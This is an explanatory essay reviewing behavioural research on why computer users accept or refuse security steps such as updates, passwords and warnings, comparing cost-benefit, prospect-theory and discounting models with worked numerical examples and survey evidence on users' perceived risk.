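# How computer users weigh security risks against immediate costs: the behavioural evidence

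## The choice a security request puts to a user

A *security decision* is a choice between accepting a protective step, with its cost, and going without it. Computer users often decide whether to install an update or put it off, heed a browser warning or click past it, and turn on two-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof besides the password, such as a texted code) or leave it off. Researchers in computer security, psychology and economics have tried to explain why many users go without protection, and a common answer is that they weigh the two options badly.

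A software update is a typical case. A user is writing a report due at noon, and a window opens over the text. It offers a new version of the browser that fixes a security hole. Installing it means a ten-minute wait and a restart. The window has two buttons, "Install now" and "Remind me later".

When a security update interrupts someone writing a report, the report is the *primary task*, the thing the user sat down to do. Installing the update is certain to take time and break the writer's train of thought, starting with the click. It also closes one way into the computer, which an attacker might never have used. An attack might come months later, if at all, and the victim might never connect it with the update. By the afternoon, the computer looks much the same whether or not the writer installed the update.

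Comparing the two sides requires an estimate of the *expected loss*, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hole carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that costs $500, and that the update removes this chance. The expected loss is then 50 cents. If the writer's time is worth $18 an hour, ten minutes cost $3, and "Remind me later" is the better choice. At a chance of one in a hundred, the expected loss rises to $5 and installing becomes the better choice. Economists would call the better choice in each case *utility-optimal*, meaning that its expected benefit to that person exceeds its cost, on the figures given. An observer who sees only the click cannot tell whether the writer chose well. In *Psychology and Usability*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, Ross Anderson makes a related point about people who settle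 for a "good enough" option in small transactions. He thinks the mistake there was made by economists who ignored the effort of working out the odds.

Users rarely have the measured figures, so they act on *perceived risk*, meaning how likely and how bad they believe a harm to be. Bruce Schneier's *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)* (2008) lists five things that people can misjudge in a security trade-off: the severity of the risk, its probability, the cost of the protection, how well the protection works, and how to compare such unlike quantities. The writer with the noon deadline has a fair idea of the cost but has to guess at the rest.

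A *reference point* is the state of affairs against which a person judges an outcome as a gain or a loss, even when they know the outcome exactly. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1984) observed that people normally think of fairly small outcomes as gains, losses or neutral outcomes, such as keeping things as they are, rather than in terms of their final wealth. A writer who expected an uninterrupted morning sees the ten minutes as a loss, while someone who had set the morning aside for maintenance would not.

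*Loss aversion* is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Schneier puts the usual ratio at 2 to 2.5 to one, and reports that most people turn down an even bet unless the possible win is at least twice the possible loss. *Present bias* is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. A user may fully intend to install an update tomorrow, then press "Remind me later" again when tomorrow comes. Anderson explains many refused updates this way, since the time, storage and bandwidth an update takes are immediate and definite, while its benefits are unpredictable and lie in the future.

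### Ryan West's explanation

Ryan West's *The Psychology of Security* (2008) brought most of these ideas together. West, a design researcher at Dell who had also done academic research on risk and decision making, wrote it in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* for people who design security systems. The article bases its claims about what users do on findings from psychology and presents no experiment of its own.

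West first claims that users do not think they are at risk. Most people believe that they drive better than average, will live longer than average, and are less likely than other people to be harmed by consumer products. It "stands to reason", West writes, that computer users feel the same about their computers. West cites a 2004 survey by America Online and the National Cyber Security Alliance, an industry and government partnership, in which about 72% of home users lacked a properly configured firewall and only a third had updated their antivirus software within the past week. According to CBS News' *Home Internet Security Is Woeful*, 77% of the 326 adults polled by telephone for the survey said they were safe from online threats, but experts who then visited their homes found spyware on 80% of the computers.

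The gap is striking, but it does not test West's claim that people think they are safer than others, because the interviewers seem to have asked people only how safe they felt. The next edition, America Online and the National Cyber Security Alliance's *AOL/NCSA Online Safety Study* (2005), offered answers from "very safe" to "not at all safe" and did not ask people to compare themselves with other users. People may also feel safe because they misjudge their protection rather than the threat, for example by wrongly believing that their firewall works.

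West next claims that safety is an abstract reward. When protection works, nothing bad happens, and people find it hard to count that as a gain. Taking the risk often offers something concrete, such as opening an attachment or seeing a web page that will not display without an add-on. West's summary is that "Users aren't stupid, they're unmotivated." They have limited attention, West adds, and save it by deciding quickly with familiar rules, which partly explains why they do not read every word of a dialog box.

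On this account, poor feedback makes the problem worse, because people learn best when consequences are immediate. A safe choice brings no immediate reward, and the harm from an unsafe one may come days or months later, or never. Each unsafe choice that passes without harm makes the next one more likely.

The effort, by contrast, is real and immediate. West's example is restricting a shared folder in Windows Vista to a chosen group of people, which takes nine steps across six windows and menus. The user right-clicks the folder, opens "Properties", picks the "Sharing" tab and presses "Share…" to reach the settings. The other five steps are typing a name, adding it, confirming, and closing two windows. West argues that these small steps add up.

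The last part of the explanation is people's tendency to gamble to avoid a sure loss, which West illustrates with two choices. In the first, a person can take $5 for certain or toss a coin to win $10 or nothing. In the second, the person must either lose $5 for certain or toss a coin and lose $10 or nothing. West reports that when Tversky and Kahneman used similar choices, 72% of people took the sure gain and 64% gambled on the loss.

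West left out the starting sums in the original problems. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, told 126 respondents to imagine themselves $300 richer and then choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. They told 128 others to imagine themselves $500 richer and choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both problems offer a choice between ending up $400 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $300 or $500 richer. Only the reference point differs, and the majority preference changed with it. Without starting sums, the two choices in West's $5 version lead to different outcomes, so a person could answer them differently without being inconsistent. Tversky and Kahneman's respondents were mostly students choosing with imagined money. The paper also notes an exception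 for small probabilities, which matters a good deal for rare attacks.

West then applies the pattern to a web page that will not display until the user installs a digital certificate (a file that vouches for the origin of software) and an ActiveX control (a small program that runs inside the browser), both from an unknown source. A user who declines is certain not to see the page, while one who installs them sees it but risks something bad happening. West expects some users to take the risk, as people did with the losing coin toss.

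This works only if the user already sees the page as something they could lose. If they instead compare the outcomes with their situation before clicking the link, declining changes nothing, and installing offers a gain with a risk. West does not say how to find out which reference point users adopt.

West's use of loss aversion has a similar problem. West argues that the effort of a security step may seem trivial to a designer, while the user feels it as a loss that outweighs the larger gain in safety. This treats safety as a gain, whereas the web page example treated a security failure as a loss. If the writer with the update sees both the ten minutes and a possible break-in as losses, loss aversion magnifies both and does not by itself favour refusing. It favours refusal only if the user sees the effort as a loss and the protection as a gain.

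### What the explanation rested on

Studies of computer users supported only part of this account. West cites them mainly to show that people have trouble with tools for encryption, authorisation and authentication, and that they often fail to recognise risks or the signs meant to alert them. One of the studies he cites, *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999), reports a test in which participants had 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with the program PGP 5.0. Most of them failed. This is good evidence that the program was hard to use, but it cannot show how people weigh protection against something they would rather be doing, because encryption was the participants' assigned task.

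West's claims about how users weigh risks come from research on other subjects. The belief that one runs less risk than others came from general research on risk perception, and the weakness of abstract rewards from a 1977 psychology paper by Borgida and Nisbett on abstract and concrete information. The preference for gambling when facing losses came from Tversky and Kahneman's problems about money and, in the same paper, about disease and surgery. West cites nothing for the passage on feedback and relies on general principles of learning. The nine steps in Windows Vista are what the software requires, and there is no record of how many users gave up partway or how much the steps bothered them. West also writes that people under time pressure attend most to losses that affect their immediate goal, and cites a paper on user-centred security for it. The reference list includes a 1974 paper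 by Wright on this subject that the text never cites, so the reference number is probably wrong.

Parts of the argument predate West's article. Whitten and Tygar had already written that security is usually a secondary goal. In *Psychology and Security Resource Page*, Anderson credits Alessandro Acquisti with being the first, in 2004, to apply ideas such as optimism bias and hyperbolic discounting (a model of present bias) to privacy and security behaviour. Schneier, writing three months before West, used Tversky and Kahneman's work in much the same way, but reported finding no research on whether people make security trade-offs as they make economic ones.

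West's advice to designers depends on the supposed cause of users' insecure choices. If safety is too abstract, software should show users the threats it has blocked. If users do not notice risk, security messages should look and sound different from other messages. If security takes too much effort, designers should remove steps and ship secure default settings, which most users never change. A designer with a limited budget would want to know which cause applies.

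### Three claims and the evidence they need

One of the explanation's three claims is that users treat gains and losses inconsistently. Testing this requires offering two groups the same security choice, with the same outcomes and probabilities, but describing it to one group by what they can keep or win and to the other by what they can lose. More risk-taking in the second group would support the claim, while similar choices in both groups would count against it. West's $5 coin tosses cannot settle the question because the two choices have different outcomes.

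Another claim is that users underestimate a risk because it is abstract and out of sight. Testing whether they underestimate it requires comparing the risk they perceive with how often the same harm happens to them and how much damage it does. Most people saying they are safer than the average user is weaker evidence, because if attackers do most of their damage to a small group, most people do face a below-average risk. Testing whether abstraction is the cause requires a separate experiment, in which researchers make the threat more concrete and see whether people's estimates or choices change.

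The remaining claim is that users give immediate costs more weight than the expected loss avoided would justify. To test this, an experimenter has to fix the cost of a protective step and the probability and size of the harm, then find people who refuse protection that is worth more than it costs on those figures. Finding that people refuse more often as the step gets longer is not enough, because effort is a real cost and ought to count. Even refusing worthwhile protection may come from another error, such as misreading the probability, rather than from the cost being immediate. The pattern that would indicate present bias is a reversal, in which someone agrees on Monday to install an update on Tuesday, then puts it off on Tuesday although the costs and risks are unchanged. In ordinary work the costs seldom stay the same, because Tuesday may bring a deadline.

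## Three models of why a user refuses protection

For the writer with the noon deadline, the ten-minute update costs $3 of working time (at $18 an hour) and removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $500 to an attack over the coming year. Installing it is the better choice because the expected loss is $5, but the writer still presses "Remind me later".

Researchers use three kinds of model to explain why a user refuses protection. In a cost-benefit model, the user's true costs or risks differ from the estimated ones, and refusing may be sensible. Under prospect theory, a psychological model of choice under risk, a person can know the costs and risks exactly and still give them the wrong weight. Models of *discounting*, which means valuing an outcome less the later it comes, attribute the refusal to the delay between an immediate cost and a benefit some months away.

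### Costs and benefits

Under the cost-benefit rule, a person should accept a protective step when its burden is smaller than the expected loss it prevents. Cormac Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, used this rule in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* to defend users whom security experts had long called lazy. He argued that rejecting security advice is rational because following it burdens users more than the attacks do.

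Herley gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Averaged over all users, the lost time is six minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes each user longer than this to follow every day uses up more time than the attack does, even if the advice stops the attack completely. The threshold is so low because everyone has to follow the advice every day, while only one user in a hundred would otherwise become a victim that year.

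Small demands on many users' time also add up to large sums. Herley counted 180 million online adults in the United States and valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. An hour a year from each of them is worth $2.6 billion, and a minute a day is worth $15.9 billion a year. According to Herley, people who write security advice treat this time as free.

Herley examined three kinds of advice, including advice about passwords. Websites commonly ask for long passwords with mixed characters, and tell users not to write them down, share them, keep them for long or reuse them. An earlier study by Herley and Dinei Florêncio estimated that a typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, with each password used on 3.9 sites. Using a different password for every account would nearly quadruple the number to remember. Length and odd characters add little on a site that locks an account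 after a few wrong guesses, where a six-digit PIN would do. They add nothing against phishing (tricking a user into entering the password on a fake site) or a program that records keystrokes.

Herley also tried to estimate the maximum benefit of password advice from a remark by PayPal's security chief that fraud ran at 41 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Herley took this as a share of revenue, wrote it as 0.49%, and arrived at $8.8 million a year. That is about 13 cents for each of PayPal's 70 million users, or one minute of work a year at the minimum wage. The estimate is shaky because 41 basis points is 0.41%, and payment firms usually quote fraud as a share of the money they move, which is many times their revenue.

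The advice on recognising fake web addresses grew as attackers adapted. Early advice warned against addresses made only of numbers. Attackers then swapped in look-alike characters, such as the digit 1 for the letter l in "PayPal", and later put a company's real name at the front of their own addresses. A user now has to learn which part of an address shows its owner, and then learn the exceptions. Bank of Ireland, for instance, ran its online banking at an address that did not contain the bank's name.

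Herley put annual phishing losses in the United States at $60 million, or 33 cents per online adult. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that equals less than three minutes of work a year. Counting victims' time gives a similar figure. If phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average user loses 2.2 minutes a year. Reading web addresses for one minute a day to avoid phishing would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long.

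Certificate errors are the warnings a browser shows when it cannot confirm who runs a website. Herley found that almost none of the phishing sites on a public list called PhishTank used certificates, and that the few exceptions used valid ones, so visitors to those sites would see no error. The errors people saw came almost entirely from legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates. Herley knew of no user whom a certificate error had saved from harm, and concluded that, to a good approximation, all such errors were false alarms. This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic on phishing, because a user who turns back at a warning and so escapes an attack leaves no record.

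An advantage of Herley's method is that it needs only an upper bound on the benefit of security advice. If following the advice costs more than the whole harm, nobody has to estimate how well the advice works. But the method still needs the probability and size of the harm, and Herley conceded that for most attacks nobody had these numbers. Without them, experts cannot show that their advice is worth following, and it is just as hard to show that users have weighed it correctly. Herley partly fills the gap by inferring the answer from behaviour, writing that "users have decided that the cost is far too great". As a test of rationality this is circular, since any refusal would count as proof that the step cost too much. A proper test needs a cost and a benefit that are set independently of users' choices, as in experiments that set both for two-factor authentication.

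The daily-effort calculation is also of little use for judging steps that people take once. The attack in Herley's illustration justifies six minutes of effort a year. By that measure, a ten-minute update that protects for one year isn't worth the effort, but a ten-minute settings change that protects for two years is. In the writer's case, the $5 expected loss is worth almost 17 minutes, so installing is worthwhile by Herley's own rule.

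### Objections and recent loss figures

One objection to Herley is that averages hide people with much to lose. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where victims in the United States and elsewhere report online crime. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, an average of $20,699 per complaint. Complainants aged 60 or over reported about $38,000 each, and those under 20 about $2,100. For someone with $20,699 at stake, a $3 update is worth installing even if it reduces the chance of losing that money by only one in 6,900. Herley's rule allows for such people, and Herley recommended aiming education at those most at risk. The objection does show that some users may be wrong to ignore advice even if following it costs the population more than it saves.

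Another objection is that the user's own calculation excludes harm to other people. An attacker can use one person's infected computer to attack strangers, or use an employee's email account to divert the employer's payments. The FBI recorded $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025. This harm can be left out when judging whether refusal serves the user's own interest, but not when judging whether society would gain from the protection, because the harm to others can exceed what the user saves by refusing.

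Herley pointed out that large American banks promised to cover unauthorised withdrawals in full, and that federal rules capped a customer's liability at $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days. A phished customer might therefore lose only time. However, many victims now move the money themselves. According to the US consumer protection agency (FTC, 2026), some of the costliest scams begin with a fake security alert, after which people transfer their savings to "protect" them. People reported losing $3.5 billion to all kinds of impostors in 2025. The banks' promise may not cover transfers that customers make themselves. But updates and strong passwords would not have prevented those transfers, so the losses add little to the expected benefit of most security steps. Gaps in refunds also don't change Herley's 33-cent figure, because it already assumes that users bear every phishing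 loss.

The new totals raise the 33 cents. The FBI recorded $215.8 million in losses from phishing and spoofing in 2025, which is $1.20 for each of Herley's 180 million adults, or about ten minutes a year at the minimum wage. This figure is certainly too low, because most victims never file a report. Someone whose password was phished may also be counted under another heading, such as identity theft. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026) cites an FTC estimate that Americans lost $196 billion to fraud in one year, compared with $12.5 billion reported in 2024. If phishing went unreported to the same degree, the loss would be about $19 per adult, which would justify 26 seconds of effort a day.

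On these figures, Herley's conclusion about reading addresses for a minute a day still holds, but it does not extend to every security step. A step that took ten minutes a year would cost $1.21 at the minimum wage, so it would be worth taking to avoid a $19 loss if it really did stop phishing.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 as a description of how people choose between risky options. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised it and estimated the formulas that many researchers still use. One formula turns dollars into subjective value, measured from the reference point:

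v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent of 0.88 means each further dollar matters a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25, usually written λ (lambda), measures loss aversion.

The other formula describes *probability weighting*, which means treating probabilities as larger or smaller than stated:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with c = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

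The value of a gamble with one possible loss is the value of the loss multiplied by the weight of its probability. For losses, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.040, four times the actual probability, and a 50% chance gets 0.454.

These numbers came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In three one-hour sessions, a computer showed each student a gamble and a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The point at which a student switched showed which sure amount they valued as much as the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student separately and reported the medians. The students received $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by pointing to other experiments in which real payment made little difference.

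We can first apply the formulas to the writer's choice by assuming that both options look like losses, one a sure loss of $3 and the other a 1% chance of losing $500.

Installing: −2.25 × 3^0.88 = −2.25 × 2.63 = −5.9

Waiting: 0.040 × (−2.25) × 500^0.88 = −2.25 × 9.41 = −21.2

Installing is by far the less painful option. With these parameters, the writer would give up as much as $12.80, or 43 minutes, to eliminate a risk with an expected loss of $5.

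Loss aversion does not affect this result, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both sides. The comparison is between 2.63 and 9.41, and it would come out the same way with a factor of 1 or 10. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) note in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that this factor, λ, cancels whenever all the outcomes are losses, so researchers need gambles that mix gains and losses to measure it. The popular account that users refuse security because they weigh losses more heavily than gains therefore cannot apply to a user who sees both the effort and the attack as losses.

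The size of the probability does matter, and it works against the popular account too. In Tversky and Kahneman's data, attitudes to risk followed a fourfold pattern. A person is risk-averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, and risk-seeking if they prefer the gamble. The students' choices divided like this:

| | Probability of 10% or less | Probability of 50% or more |
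|---|---|---|
| Gains | 78% risk-seeking | 88% risk-averse |
| Losses | 80% risk-averse | 87% risk-seeking |

The whole pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students. People tend to gamble when a loss is probable and pay to avoid it when it is improbable. Tversky and Kahneman linked the overweighting of small probabilities to the popularity of both lotteries and insurance. An update that removes a rare danger is a form of insurance.

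West's coin toss belongs in the bottom right-hand cell of that table. For a choice between losing $5 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $10, the formulas (leaving out the common factor of 2.25) give 4.12 for the sure loss and 3.44 for the gamble. People take the gamble because it feels like the smaller loss. With these parameters, if the expected loss stays at $5, people switch from gambling to paying when the chance of loss falls to roughly one in four. West noticed that the probability in a security decision "is generally less and often unknown", but wrote that the principle "holds true". It does not hold for small stated probabilities, where prospect theory predicts that users will buy the protection.

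A refusal can still fit the theory if the price is high enough. Under the formulas, the writer would pay at most about $2.20 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $500, and so would refuse a $3 update. But that maximum is still more than four times the expected loss of 50 cents.

West's conclusion can still hold for some users. Tversky and Kahneman warned that the weighting function is unreliable near its ends, because people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. They were confident in the fit only between 5% and 95%, so the weight of 0.040 for a 1% chance is an extrapolation. Their few data points at 1% also suggest overweighting. The median student would accept a sure loss of $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400, and $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200. But a user who treats the risk as nil gives it a weight of zero, and then any effort is too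 much. Users may also learn how often attacks happen from their own uneventful past, which simulations with repeated choices can examine. In both cases, users refuse protection because of how they treat the probability, not because they like to gamble on losses.

Loss aversion affects the choice again if the writer sees the ten minutes as a loss and the protection as a gain, and values the two separately. The $3 cost counts as −5.9, as before. A 1% chance of being $500 better off counts as 0.055 × 500^0.88, or 13.1, using the probability weight for gains, so the writer still installs the protection. Loss aversion has lowered the highest acceptable price from $12.80 to about $7.40, which is still above the $5 that the protection is worth. The writer would refuse at $3 only if the loss-aversion factor were about 5 instead of 2.25.

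### How large loss aversion is

Studies almost never report average loss aversion as high as 5. The published version of *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles that appeared between 1992 and 2017. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The median of the raw estimates was lower, at 1.69, because a minority of high values pulled the mean up.

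Other ways of pooling give smaller estimates of loss aversion. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart refitted one model to the original data from published experiments with mixed gambles and got an average of 1.31 from 19 estimates. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of language models' choices, summarises Yechiam and Zeif's reanalysis of data from Brown and colleagues. Yechiam and Zeif kept only gambles with gains and losses of equal size in no particular order, and found 1.07, which they could not distinguish from no loss aversion.

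The disagreement over loss aversion is partly about stakes. Zeif and Yechiam (2023), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, argue that people do not weight small losses more than small gains. Bleichrodt (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, replies that such studies confuse loss aversion with two other parts of prospect theory, the curved value function and probability weighting. A test that separated the three found loss aversion at both small and high stakes, with losses weighted 1.25 to 1.45 times as heavily as gains. Most security steps take a user a few minutes, so they fall among the small losses for which loss aversion is most disputed.

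Estimates of loss aversion also depend on whom researchers ask. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys, with real payments, of representative samples totalling 3,000 Americans. The researchers offered 1,000 of them an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet that loses money on average, and 60% took it. Among 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh, 28% took a very similar bet. A panel of 87 economists had guessed the students' figure almost exactly and had expected the same of the general public. Across their samples, the researchers classed around half of Americans as loss-tolerant, meaning that they weight losses less than gains. People with high scores on cognitive tests were more often loss-averse. Most earlier estimates came from student samples, which are a poor guide to the people who click through warnings at home.

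The loss-aversion factor can be high among people who run businesses. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) reports interviews with owners and managers in a competitive industry, 74% of whom had a factor above 1 and 30% above 3. The same study estimated the factor from thousands of staffing decisions at a retail chain, where loss aversion disappeared on busy days. That result is hard to reconcile with West's expectation that people under time pressure attend most to immediate losses.

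Some critics doubt that the classic experiments measured loss aversion at all. In Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, the researcher David Gal recalls experiments in which people were slow to part with a mug, or to offer money for one. Gal came to suspect that most of them did not care and kept what they had out of inertia. Inertia would explain why users choose "Remind me later" equally well, without any weighing of gains and losses.

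A lower loss-aversion factor makes it harder to explain why the writer would refuse the update. If the ten minutes count as a loss and the protection as a gain, a factor of 1.955 raises the highest acceptable price from $7.40 to $8.70, and a factor of 1.31 raises it to $13.70. The two parts of prospect theory that push the writer towards refusing protection against a stated 1% risk are a large loss-aversion factor and the curved value function, which shrinks the $500 relative to the $3. Recent estimates of the loss-aversion factor have mostly been smaller.

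Researchers also disagree about the curve for losses. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Imai and others in which 24% of the estimates for losses had an exponent of 1 or more, meaning each further dollar lost hurts at least as much as the last. The same paper cites two studies that put the exponent at 0.975. Using 0.975 with the 1992 weights raises what the writer would pay, when both options look like losses, from $12.80 to about $18, which strengthens the prediction that people buy protection against a small stated risk.

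### Discounting

Neither model so far has a place for time. The ten minutes go now, and the benefit is spread over the following year. Søgnen, Szekeres and Snekkenes, in *Implementation of Information Security Controls Now or Later*, give the standard hyperbolic formula for the present value of a later outcome:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay and k is the person's discount rate. A higher k means more impatience. The value drops steeply over the first days of delay and more gently after that. This can produce reversals, in which someone prefers the larger, later of two rewards when both are far off but switches to the smaller one as it gets close.

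Economists often use a simpler form of discounting, in which whatever happens now counts in full and everything later counts at a fixed fraction. The full version also applies an ordinary discount for each period of delay, but this example leaves that out. Suppose a writer weights everything later by 0.7 and values her time at $18 an hour. A 0.72% chance of the $500 attack is an expected loss of $3.60, or 12 minutes of her time. The update takes 10 minutes now and saves 12 later, but she counts those 12 as only 8.4, so she refuses it.

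If the user installs the update today, the cost of 10 counts in full and the saving counts as 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. The cost is larger, so the user puts off the update. If the user installs it tomorrow, both the cost and the saving are in the future, so today the cost counts as only 0.7 × 10 = 7. That is less than 8.4, so the user plans to install it tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the cost is immediate again and counts as 10 against 8.4. The user can delay indefinitely in this way, each day sincerely intending to install the update the next day.

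A user who foresees the problem will still put off the update, because today its cost of 10 exceeds its benefit of 8.4. But that user can agree today to have the computer install the update tomorrow night, since from today's point of view the cost then counts as 7 and the benefit as 8.4. This agreement is a *commitment device*, an arrangement made now that binds or prompts a person to act later. A cost-benefit calculator does not need one, because they would install the update today.

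The 10-and-12 example works because the cost and the saving are close. With a weight of 0.7, present bias blocks a worthwhile update only if the saving is less than 1.43 times the cost (1 divided by 0.7). In this example, any weight above 0.83 would get the update done today. In the original problem, the expected loss of $5 counts as $3.50 after the discount, which still exceeds the $3 cost, so the user installs at once. The user would refuse only with a weight below 0.6. The 0.7 is only an illustration, and the prediction depends heavily on it.

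The hyperbolic formula gives a slower kind of reversal. The median employee in the study by Søgnen and colleagues had a discount rate of about 0.0087 a day for money. Suppose the saving of 12 arrives 30 days after the update. If the update is due today, the saving is worth 12/1.26, or 9.5, which is less than the cost of 10, so the user waits. If the update is 60 days away, the cost is worth 6.57 today and the saving 6.73, so the user agrees. The user starts to agree when the update is about 35 days away. This user would therefore turn down an update next week, whereas the user with the 0.7 weight would agree to one tomorrow.

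Søgnen and colleagues also tested whether discount rates predict what people do about security. They surveyed 135 employees of three Norwegian organisations, using a standard questionnaire about money and two new ones about security. One of the new questionnaires asked people to choose between spending less time on a security measure now and more time on it later, for example 21 minutes now or 60 minutes in 14 days. The employees also reported how long they had used five protections, including 2FA and automatic updates. None of the three discount rates predicted the use of these protections, whereas a six-question scale of attitudes to security explained 22% of the variation in their use.

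This result is weak evidence against discounting as an explanation. Follow-up answers from two of the organisations showed that most of the protections were defaults for all staff, so the employees had chosen few of them. More than half of the sample worked in IT or information security. Most respondents also preferred the shorter task now to the longer one later, which Søgnen and colleagues read as evidence against the idea that people put security off. The example question is a weak test of that idea, because a user who weights later effort by 0.7 would count 60 minutes later as 42 and still choose 21 minutes now.

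The size of present bias is unsettled, as is the size of loss aversion. Søgnen and colleagues describe the findings on discounting as mixed and often contradictory. The reviews they cite found that people discount money, health and other outcomes at different rates, although someone who is impatient about one tends to be impatient about the others. A rate measured with money may therefore be a poor guide to how someone discounts a tedious ten-minute task.

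### What would tell the models apart

The models are easiest to compare by holding the $3 update and the $500 attack fixed and finding the chance of attack at which each model predicts the user will install today. A single refusal when the chance is below the user's threshold doesn't show which model is right, so the useful observations are those that vary the probability, the description or the date. Prospect theory's thresholds lie well below 5%, where its formulas are least reliable.

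| Model of the user | Installs today if the chance of attack is above | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs cost against expected loss | 0.6% | The choice follows the expected loss, and neither the wording nor the date changes it |
| Prospect theory, effort and attack both seen as losses | about 0.15% | The user pays for protection that costs more than the expected loss |
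| Prospect theory, effort seen as a loss and safety as a gain | about 0.25% | Describing safety as a gain instead of an avoided loss lowers what the user will pay |
| Treats a small risk as nil | No small chance is enough | The user refuses even very cheap protection, and changes course when the risk becomes vivid or large |
| Hyperbolic discounting, saving 30 days after the update | about 0.76% | The user refuses today, and agrees to the same update only if it is weeks away |
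| Present bias, later outcomes weighted by 0.7 | about 0.86% | The user refuses today, agrees to tomorrow, and refuses again when tomorrow comes |

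## Surveys of how much risk users think they face

In the worked examples, the writer with the noon deadline knew that the chance of an attack was 1%. Real users have to estimate it themselves, and West's first claim was that they underestimate it because they think harm happens to other people.

Researchers study users' beliefs about risk by asking them to compare their own risk with that of others, to rate hazards on scales such as dread and familiarity, or to explain in an interview who attackers are and what they want. The answers are evidence of perceived risk, so a researcher who wants to show that people underestimate a risk also has to measure the risk itself.

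### Comparing one's own risk with other people's

*Comparative optimism* is the belief that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to the average person. In the usual test, which comes from the psychologist Neil Weinstein, participants compare their chance of, say, heart disease with that of the average student of their age and sex, and circle a number from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Individual risks must average out to the average risk, so researchers take a group average below zero as a sign of bias.

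In *Unrealistic optimism in internet events*, Campbell, Greenauer and colleagues (2007) asked 97 students to compare their chances of experiencing 31 good and bad online events with those of the average student at their school. The students thought the good events were more likely to happen to them and the bad ones less likely. Heavy internet users were more optimistic than light users.

Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2005), in *I Am Fine but You Are Not*, surveyed 248 master's students in business who also had jobs. The students rated the security risk to their own information systems, to a friend's, and to those of an average person of similar background, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). On average, they rated their own risk at 3.9, the friend's at 4.3 and the average person's at 4.8. Average ratings of control over security threats were highest for themselves (4.9), followed by the friend (4.6)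 and the average person (4.1). Students who felt more in control rated their own risk lower and other people's higher.

In *Unrealistic optimism on information security management* (2012), the same researchers found a similar pattern among executives responsible for information systems. The executives were most optimistic when they compared themselves with someone distant, with whom they exchanged little information.

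These results fit West's claim. Rhee and colleagues went further and argued that some of their students must be wrong, because most people cannot realistically be safer than the average person. For rare harms, however, most people can be safer than average.

### How most people can face less than the average risk

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias at all can produce the usual results. Suppose criminals will break into the accounts of 5% of users this year, and everyone somehow knows in advance whether they will be a victim. The average person's risk is 5%. For 95% of users the true risk is zero, so they circle −1, a little less likely than average. The other 5% circle +3, the highest number on the scale. The group average is

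0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.80

Researchers would usually interpret this group's answers as optimistic, even though everyone answered truthfully. The answers would average zero only if each future victim circled +19.

Nobody has such foresight, but partial knowledge has a similar effect. If 80% of users are careful and face a 2% risk, while 20% reuse one password everywhere and face a 17% risk, the average risk is again 5%. If the careful users circle −1 and the careless ones +3, the average rating is −0.2.

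Small samples add to the problem because they are more likely to include too few victims, who would raise the average, than too many. If 5% of users are victims, a sample of 100 will by chance contain fewer than five victims 44% of the time and more than five 38% of the time.

People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are. For example, a careful user might believe that hackers break into 20% of accounts a year, when the true figure is 5%, and put her own risk at 10%. She would count as optimistic on the comparative test, even though her estimate of her own risk is twice the true average.

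Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, tested whether any bias remained after controlling for these effects. Rare good events help to distinguish optimism from a statistical effect. Optimistic people should think such events more likely to happen to them than to others. If the effect is statistical, people should appear pessimistic, because most of them will miss out. In five studies they found no remaining optimism, and in two of these participants overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

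Those studies dealt with life events in general rather than computer security, so optimism about online harms might still be real, but the online surveys do not show whether it is. Campbell and colleagues found optimism about good events, but this would count against the statistical explanation only if the events were rare, and researchers in this field have mostly chosen common ones.

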